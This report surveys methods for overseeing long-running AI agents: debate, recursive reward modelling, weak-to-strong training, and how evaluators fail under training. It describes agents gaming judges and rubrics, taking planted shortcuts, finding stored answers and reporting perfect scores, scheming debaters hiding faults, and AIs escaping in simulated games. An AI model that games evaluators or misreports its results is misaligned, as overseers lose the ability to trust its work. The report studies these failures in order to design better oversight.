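Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains assistants to help people judge an agent's work. People might first train an assistant to judge whether a script converts dates correctly, which they can check themselves. With its help, they judge whether a set of scripts will produce correct bills, and use those judgements to train a second assistant, which then helps them judge entire migrations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such methods, says it is too early to tell whether this works better for real agents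 than debate or rewards for single steps.

Errors in the easy judgements affect all the judgements built on them. Suppose each judgement combines four from the level below and has a 1% chance of introducing an error of its own. Assume also that errors are independent and that any error below makes the judgement above it wrong. The chance that a judgement at level *k* is correct is then

c_k = 0.99 × (c_{k−1})⁴, with c₀ = 0.99

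The error rate is 1% for the simplest judgements, 4.9% one level up, 19% two levels up and 57% three levels up. The last rate is so high because the final verdict depends on 85 judgements. In practice, some errors would cancel or have no effect, and a good evaluator would notice some of the contradictions between its assistants.

Errors that the assistants learn in training are harder to notice. If the people who train the first assistant approve every script that runs without an error message, it will learn to approve scripts that ignore time zones. People who rely on it will then approve migrations with the wrong appointment times, and the second assistant will learn from those approvals. Adding more levels would not correct the mistake unless someone checked the appointment times in another way.

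The way a company splits the work also determines which faults it can find. Assistants who each check one hour of the migration will all miss the loss of the 3,000 records, just as no single piece of a split log shows it. The missing customers are easy to find if each assistant instead follows a group of customers from the old database to the new one. The evaluator must know enough about the task to choose the second division, and a weak evaluator might lack that knowledge.

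### The gap between overseer and agent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between two models. They set up games in which one model, the guard, tries to catch or stop another. They then gave each model a separate Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, for playing each side. A guard with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

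P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

Engels and colleagues used these results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Smaller gaps between the models make each stage more likely to succeed, but they also require more stages, any of which can fail.

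Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at both judging and deceiving. If the overseer would have a 400-point advantage against an equally able model, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Using two stages raises this to 58%, but using four raises it to only 52%. If neither side would have an advantage between equally able models, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, and using two stages lowers this to 6%. Nested oversight therefore helps only if judging is easier than deceiving for equally able models.

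For the four games they tested, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages:

| Game | The guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

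The rates fall further when the gap is larger. In Debate, a judge who chose at random would win 50% of the time, so its much higher rate is not directly comparable with the others. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to detect.

A company can't use these rates as estimates of its own risk. The researchers told models to play adversaries but did not train them to deceive. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although a mistake at one stage could affect every later one. Most importantly, losing the game does not make a model trustworthy, so for nested oversight to work in practice, each stage would have to produce a model that there are separate reasons to trust.

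### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two copies of a strong model argue in front of a weaker judge. Training rewards whichever copy convinces the judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

In a debate about the migration, one copy might claim that the new database holds every customer. Its opponent replies that 3,000 are missing, and the first copy answers that those records were duplicates. The opponent then gives the ID of a customer who appears once in the old database and never in the new one. The evaluator can settle the dispute with two searches, without understanding any of the agent's scripts.

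Debate can also settle questions whose full justification would be too long to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer quickly even when a justification that a person could check would be far too long to write out. In recursive debate, the models divide a claim into smaller claims and argue about only one of them in each round. If a critic can keep identifying which half of the remaining actions contains a fault, it can lead the evaluator to the faulty one among the migration's 5,760 actions in 13 rounds. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard problems this way if both debaters had unlimited computing power.

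### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions in experiments, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example is a very large number that a quick test shows to have factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But they saw no easy way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones in the physics debates.

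A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. It chooses a supporting claim that is very likely to be true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to defend almost anything.

A dishonest debater can exploit the number of steps in a long trajectory. Suppose a critic knows from next month's simulated bills that the migration lost some data, but can't tell which of the 5,760 steps was responsible. The agent replies that the simulation must be wrong and offers to defend any step. If only one step is faulty and the critic picks a step at random, it has a 1 in 5,760 chance of finding the fault. A dishonest critic could also claim that a perfect migration had a fault somewhere, and the evaluator would find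 it hard to tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to stay correct despite a few. They believe the difficulty of finding flaws may also limit decomposition, since an evaluator that splits a question into parts still has to find the one part that was answered wrongly.

### Prover-estimator debate

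*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim, labels its probability too high or too low, and defends that label in the next round. A person judges the final subclaim.

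In simplified form, the prover's reward for challenging a probability *p* is

reward = direction × (truth − p)

The direction is +1 if the prover labels *p* too low and −1 if it labels *p* too high, while truth is 1 or 0. The estimator gets the opposite reward. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither model can identify which, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover labels one of these probabilities too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average reward is zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by making an argument whose flaw neither model can find.

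Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover gets a positive average reward against any estimator, provided it can answer all the subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power. This second result does not require a stable argument, so the method will reject some true claims rather than accept false ones.

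An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4.

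The claim that all 5,760 steps of the migration were correct is much less stable, because a single error makes it false. If the prover halves the trajectory in each round, ρ is 2 and the debate takes 13 rounds. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only

1/ρ^(13+1) = 1/2¹⁴ = 1/16,384

Random variation in training could easily obscure such a small reward. Smaller rewards also require more precise estimates, and the theorem's bound on the estimator's computing power grows with the square of the precision. Using fewer rounds with more subclaims in each increases another factor in the bound, 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

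A better argument would use several separate checks of the finished database, such as customer numbers, account balances and simulated bills, so that the conclusion would still hold if one check were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for software, in which the prover supplies enough tests to make the code credible even if no single test is decisive.

The theorem assumes that the final human judgement is correct and that training finds the strategies it describes. Its first version also defined stability incorrectly, which the researchers fixed in July 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists trying such methods with real language models as an open problem. It also warns that a debater might deliberately avoid finding a flaw that it could find. Two copies of a scheming agent could both stay silent about the missing customers, and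 a weak evaluator would have no way to know.

### When debate helps a model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler kind of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model solved each problem and defended its solution, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

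| Strong model and judge | Change in F1, percentage points | Judge checked the work, no critic | With critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The benefit also depended on the instructions, and a simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. Further rounds made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

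In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief, so these figures measure how well debate corrects misconceptions. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

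Training may give debate an advantage that does not appear in a single round of judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a frozen, weaker model judged the results. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. This result is more useful than the difference in peaks, because a developer could not tell when to stop training on a task with no known answers.

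Without a word limit, the critic in the debate learned to win almost every exchange by writing at length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, letting the solver reply to the critic helped. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

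The judges in these three experiments assessed single answers or claims. *AgentHorizon* and *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* tested judges on whole trajectories, but without debate, so none of these five recent experiments tested whether debate helps to judge trajectories.

Debate might help more with trajectories than with short answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that earlier studies found its clearest benefits when debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. A log of 2.9 million tokens is nearly as inaccessible to a weak evaluator, and a critic could direct the evaluator to steps 1,000, 3,000 and 5,700. But the critic would first have to notice how those steps are connected, and the evaluator would still have to understand the connection.

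### Training a stronger evaluator on weaker labels

In another approach, weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels many examples and a stronger model learns from them. The stronger model may already be able to recognise a sound migration, so it could infer what the developer wants from the labels without copying every mistake.

Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the weak model makes. Suppose it labels 1,000 migrations and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, the strong model will learn the real difference between good and bad migrations more easily than it will memorise 100 exceptions. But if all 100 are migrations with matching record counts and missing customers, which the weak model labelled as successes, the rule "matching counts mean success" fits every label, and the strong model could learn that rule and judge migrations no better than the weak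 model does.

UK AISI is particularly interested in weak-to-strong methods for long tasks, because reliable labels arrive late or not at all. A company might have correct results for small migrations that finished months ago, but only a trusted model's opinions about last night's large one. The trusted model's errors on long tasks are unlikely to be random, however, since a weak model will tend to keep missing the same kinds of distant consequences.

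Researchers usually measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, which cost about $18,000. The teacher and student were both small Qwen models, tested on chat data. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The 97% figure is therefore much better evidence that agents can improve a score than that weak-to-strong training is ready for use.

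*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) tested the idea on interactive tasks. A strong model trained on a weak model's trajectories consistently did better than the weak model. It did better still when the researchers arranged the trajectories, including failures, as a tree and searched for the best combination of steps. But they trained the strong model to act and did not test whether it could judge another agent's work.

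If the small model is trusted because it is too weak to scheme, that reason does not apply to a larger model trained on its labels, even if the labels are perfect. Trusting the larger model would require a separate justification.

### Labels that agree with each other

Consistency training needs no labels from outside. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that a model finds easy to predict from one another. The second property, mutual predictability, is

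sum over all examples of log P(label of this example | all the other labels)

If the model compares three migrations, it cannot label A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, because these labels contradict each other. Among consistent sets of labels, the method favors those that follow a pattern the model already understands. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and the assistant performed about as well as a version trained with them.

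UK AISI sees a use for this in tasks such as advising on experimental design, where nobody can give reliable feedback until the experiment ends. A company could in principle use it to label the migration without waiting for the bills. But in short problems, it is usually clear which questions to compare. A claim and its negation, for example, can't both be true. For a trajectory of 5,760 actions, the model would have to find the relevant comparisons itself, and nobody knows whether agreement on a limited number of comparisons would be enough.

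Consistent labels can also be wrong. For example, a model could consistently check whether the record counts match instead of whether every customer is present, because matching counts are easier to see in a log. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that every method it tested did worse when the data contained a conspicuous pattern unrelated to the truth. Some methods also had trouble when true and false examples were unequal in number, as is normal when most trajectories are harmless. Combining several models' predictions helped with some of these patterns but did not solve the problem.

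*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and consistency training both seek, exactly or approximately, a set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability. According to its theory, this succeeds when the probabilities the model already assigns closely match how the data really arise. A model that has read thousands of accounts of database migrations may meet that condition for ordinary mistakes. It is less likely to meet it for a method no one has tried before, and without correct labels, the company might not notice the failure.

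## What training against an evaluator does to its accuracy

A company will probably test its evaluator on work that agents already produce. Training against the evaluator then leads agents to produce more of whatever scores highly, including bad work that the evaluator mistakes for good. An honest evaluator that never changes can therefore be right 99% of the time before training and wrong most of the time afterwards.

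### The best of 100

Suppose an agent writes scripts to convert the customer records, and 1% of its scripts are bad but get the top score. A company that picks one script at random gets such a script 1% of the time. If the agent writes 100 scripts independently and the company uses the one with the highest score, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the overrated scripts outrank all the good ones. If another 4% of scripts are good and get the same top score, and the company picks randomly among the tied scripts, the chance of picking a bad one falls to about 20%. If the evaluator gives the bad scripts only middling scores, choosing the highest-scoring script excludes them. Only errors at the top of the scale matter, and they are a small part of what an ordinary accuracy test measures.

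An evaluator's rarer errors take more searching to find. Suppose one script in 10,000 is overrated enough to outscore all the accurately rated ones. Picking the highest-scoring script would select an overrated one about 1% of the time from 100 scripts, but 63% of the time from 10,000. Reinforcement learning also tries many outputs and favours the high scorers, though it doesn't pick the best of a fixed number. Once an overrated output is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to produce it again.

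### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how both reward models scored its answers. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

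They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over its new outputs of

log [P_after(output) / P_before(output)]

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Making an output certain when it had a 1% chance before takes log 100, or about 4.6. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) when choosing the best of *n* outputs

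R = d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reverses it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

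Normally distributed noise in the small reward model can't explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean better work on average, though the improvement would be smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to outputs unlike any that the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They thought their own models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

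### Judges with rubrics

Developers now often use a general language model as the judge and give it a rubric for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained small open models this way on medical and science questions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, so that they could tell when the model began to exploit it.

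| Study | Trained model and judge | Independent measure | When the gap opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, a test with rubrics by physicians | Score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Score peaked around step 240, then declined |
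| Yang and colleagues, science | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Score peaked near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-27B with a planted bias | The judge's score without the bias, which was also part of the reward | Between steps 68 and 478 in six settings, never in two |

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a panel of three frontier models from different companies apply the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Yet GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when grading the untrained model's answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little of this problem. With a stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92%, the share stayed between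 15% and 21%.

But the stronger judge could not correct the rubric. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of medical questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and little went to avoiding errors. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, more of them false. Similarly, a rubric for a database migration that lists backups, logs and documentation could reward a long, tidy report even if customer records are missing from the database.

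Most of these independent measures are also scores given by models. A constant bias in Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, but a bias that grew as the answers changed could. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts and found that it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. All three studies trained models to write single answers rather than carry out long trajectories, which is a more important limit for long-running agents.

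### Which mistakes training finds

In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the model never exploited the planted bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the behaviour that the bias favoured. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this idea into a prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They multiplied how often the model wrote each kind of worthless answer before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result exposure.

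Suppose 2% of the agent's scripts ignore time zones, and the evaluator accepts 40% of those. Another 0.1% delete awkward records, and the evaluator accepts 95% of those. Among 256 scripts, we would expect about two that ignore time zones to be rewarded, compared with 0.24 that delete records. Training should therefore reinforce the time zone error first, even though the evaluator is much worse at noticing deletions.

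Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a hidden program that checked the answers. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that kind in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it could be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was open to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while another with 93.3% accuracy was open to it in only one.

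In these experiments, the original model wrote worthless answers of these kinds so rarely that training did not find them within 300 steps. To produce the effect, the researchers first had to teach it to write them more often. Agents may need less of this preparation. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents working on machine-learning tasks took a planted shortcut to a better score in 57% of runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found stored answers on the computer where they were working. The runs that exploited such access all reported scores of 100%, while honest runs scored between 35% and 89%. Neither result came from training on a judge's scores, but both suggest that some agents would start with a high exposure.

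The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. When nearly every attempt fails, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and GRPO then strongly reinforces it. Long tasks are often this hard. MONA would remove the incentive to prepare a hack over several steps, but an agent can still exploit an evaluator's mistake about a single step.

### Mistakes that survive review

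Bowkis and colleagues build on this effect in a broader argument about agents that do safety research and learn from people's approval. They assume the agents aren't scheming, but argue that the mistakes left in the research will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, that many will be unlike human mistakes, and that agents will tend to share them. A large body of research could then look convincing yet support a false conclusion about whether a new model is safe.

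Training against an evaluator can make it miss a larger share of faults even as the work improves. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scripts are faulty and reviewers catch 90 of those. If training removes the faults they catch, the share they miss rises from 10% to 100%, but the number of faulty scripts falls from 100 to 10. The work gets worse only if the missed faults earn more reward than honest work, so that training makes them more common. The falling scores in Mahmoud's and Yang's experiments show that this can happen.

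Bowkis and colleagues add that errors could become harder to spot as training continues. Mahmoud and colleagues found little sign of this. Training mostly increased the number of errors their judges missed and barely changed the mix. The weak and strong judges missed much the same kinds, many of them mundane, such as crediting an answer that met only one of two requirements. However, a model doesn't need subtle errors to get past GPT-4o-mini, and it might learn to make them if trained against a more careful reviewer.

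There is less evidence that agents' mistakes will be unlike people's. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that tests whether a model is scheming, but names the test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Anyone shown this mistake could understand it, but a reviewer might not think to check file names. The frequency of such mistakes is unknown, and some strange mistakes may be easier to notice than familiar ones.

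The claim that models share mistakes has much better support. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve.

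Shared errors also distort the grading of other models. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers, the scores were too high for less accurate models, which made some of the same mistakes, and too low for more accurate ones. A weak trusted evaluator that relies on its own answers could therefore penalise a stronger agent for correct answers.

The argument as a whole is strongest for work that people can judge only by opinion, which is the kind of work Bowkis and colleagues intend it for. It is weaker for the migration, where someone can count the customers who would get a bill.

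### When a second evaluator adds evidence

Suppose one evaluator accepts 10% of bad work and a second accepts 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, both evaluators accept 0.5% of bad work. If the first makes every mistake the second makes, both accept 5%. If the correlation is 0.3, both accept about 2.5%.

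Training makes the correlation between the evaluators' mistakes matter more. Suppose that, after training, the first evaluator accepts all of the agent's bad work. If that work is a representative sample of the first evaluator's mistakes and the correlation is 0.3, the second evaluator accepts a quarter of it (2.5/10), instead of its usual 5%. But training usually leads the agent to exploit only one or two kinds of mistake, so the second evaluator might catch nearly all of the bad work or almost none.

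Choosing a second evaluator from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example above, the same change in correlation would lower the shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the first evaluator's error rate would lower them to 2.0% with the correlation unchanged.

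Larger panels soon stop helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes *k* judges are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 when deciding whether one sentence followed from another, so they were worth 2.2 votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Many of these items were ambiguous, which makes errors unusually common. Across Kohli's three sets of items, the figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This gives some support to the claim by Bowkis and colleagues that agents' mistakes are more alike than people's.

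Evaluators that forecast results seem to have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how similarly the models reason, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A second evaluator is more likely to add independent evidence if it checks something different from the first. A misleading comment in a conversion script could cause the same error in two models that read it, even if they come from different companies. If one of them instead looks up customer numbers in both databases, the comment can't affect its result.

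### Limiting how far training moves the agent

The over-optimisation curves are a reason to stop training before the gold score peaks. Developers also often subtract a penalty from the reward, which increases with the model's KL divergence from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

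Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far the data behind a reward model can support training. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the divergence. Once K reaches about log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. They used up to 300,000 comparisons, for which log M is 12.6. Ten times as many would raise it to 14.9 and the achievable gain by only about 9%, so buying more room with data is expensive.

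A limit on divergence does not rule out a particular hack. If 1% of scripts contain a fault, a limit of 2 still allows the rate to rise to 58%. Long trajectories make this worse, because divergence adds up over the steps. Even a small average of 0.01 per action adds up to 57.6 over 5,760 actions. If the agent changes nothing else, that is enough to make six separate actions certain when each had a 1 in 10,000 chance before.

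Stopping early also requires knowing when to stop, and the training score rarely shows this. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that is easy to compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This difference shrank as the model learned the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

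### Changing the evaluator during training

A developer can also retrain the evaluator as the agent changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so each doubling of *k* adds the same amount. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds.

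*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers through the screen, describes a system called WebRL that trains its reward model on the agent's own recent trajectories. The survey still describes keeping an evaluator reliable under sustained training as an open problem. Each round of retraining also needs new correct labels, and if these come from monthly bills, each round takes weeks. An evaluator that learns from results can also bring back the incentive for long-term hacks.

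Yang and colleagues tried a method that needs no extra calls to the judge. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria so that the model could not rely on the same ones every time. This reduced the decline in the independent score on science questions but did not prevent it. The score fell by 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria removed and by 16.4 with 50% removed, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric.

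Fixing an evaluator's known faults before training should help too, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes doing this for rubrics. But the model may then learn to exploit another fault. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of worthless answer in four runs, the model switched to another kind in every run. Improvements to a judge can also fail to carry over to cases it wasn't tuned on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 52% of the time on the full set of 54.

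### A check kept out of training

Mahmoud's and Yang's experiments could detect over-optimisation because their independent judges never affected the reward. A company can do the same with a second evaluator that doesn't affect the reward. Yang and colleagues' independent judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps. If a company used such a judge to score 1% of an agent's outputs, it would spend about 20% more on judges. In the science experiment, returning to the version from around step 200 would have avoided the entire 21.5-point fall.

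An independent evaluator still has to be able to detect the fault. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that model judges were very good at detecting reward hacking on clear programming-contest problems. It also notes that other researchers had less success, and predicts that detection will be harder in larger code bases.

Repeated use can also turn a separate check into part of training. Suppose a badly trained agent has a 5% chance of passing, and the company changes its training and tries again whenever an agent fails. If every attempt produces a badly trained agent and the results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or saving some checks for the final version.

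If a company rewards an agent for passing its monitor, the agent can earn the reward either by behaving well or by behaving badly in ways the monitor misses. UK AISI points to research in which some kinds of oversight of an agent's process led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to spot. It also warns that developers who fix each hack they find will probably leave the ones that are harder to spot. If the company keeps the monitor out of the reward, it can still use it to pause the agent or alert an engineer, and training doesn't directly reward the agent for evading it.

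## Conditions for relying on a trusted evaluator and how to test them

Keeping an evaluator out of the reward protects it from only one kind of failure. The table lists eight conditions for relying on an evaluator's scores, the failure each condition prevents, and a direct way to test each condition.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The evaluator gives its honest best judgement | It knowingly gives a harmful step a high score | Check its scores where people know the right answer and it has no sign of a test |
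| 2. It is accurate at the horizon in question | It judges commands well but misses what they lead to weeks later | Compare its forecasts with real results after the same delay |
| 3. Each scored unit is small enough to judge | It approves work that it cannot follow | Hide the same faults in units of different sizes |
| 4. Its evidence is complete and unaltered | The agent decides what the evaluator sees | Remove or change records and see whether it notices |
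| 5. Its errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's | Both overlook the same mistake | Show it mistakes that the agent has really made |
| 6. Its accuracy survives training | The agent learns to exploit its errors | Repeat the tests on the trained agent's work |
| 7. It covers all relevant work and answers in time | Harm happens where the evaluator does not look, or before it answers | Compare its records with a separate list of the agent's actions, and time its answers |
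| 8. Uncertain or irreversible cases wait for a person | One wrong score causes permanent damage | Stage such cases and see whether the agent stops |

Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. An honest and accurate evaluator will still approve the loss of the 3,000 customer records if the agent has edited the log.

### Tests where someone knows the answer

Suppose the company has records of 100 old migrations and knows how the bills turned out. The company can show the evaluator each record up to the evening the job ended and ask how likely the bills are to be right. The evaluator must not have seen the results, for instance in its training data. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests a demanding version of this test. Developers would hold out training data from after 2020, then check whether their agents forecast better than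 people and discover the key results of major research fields.

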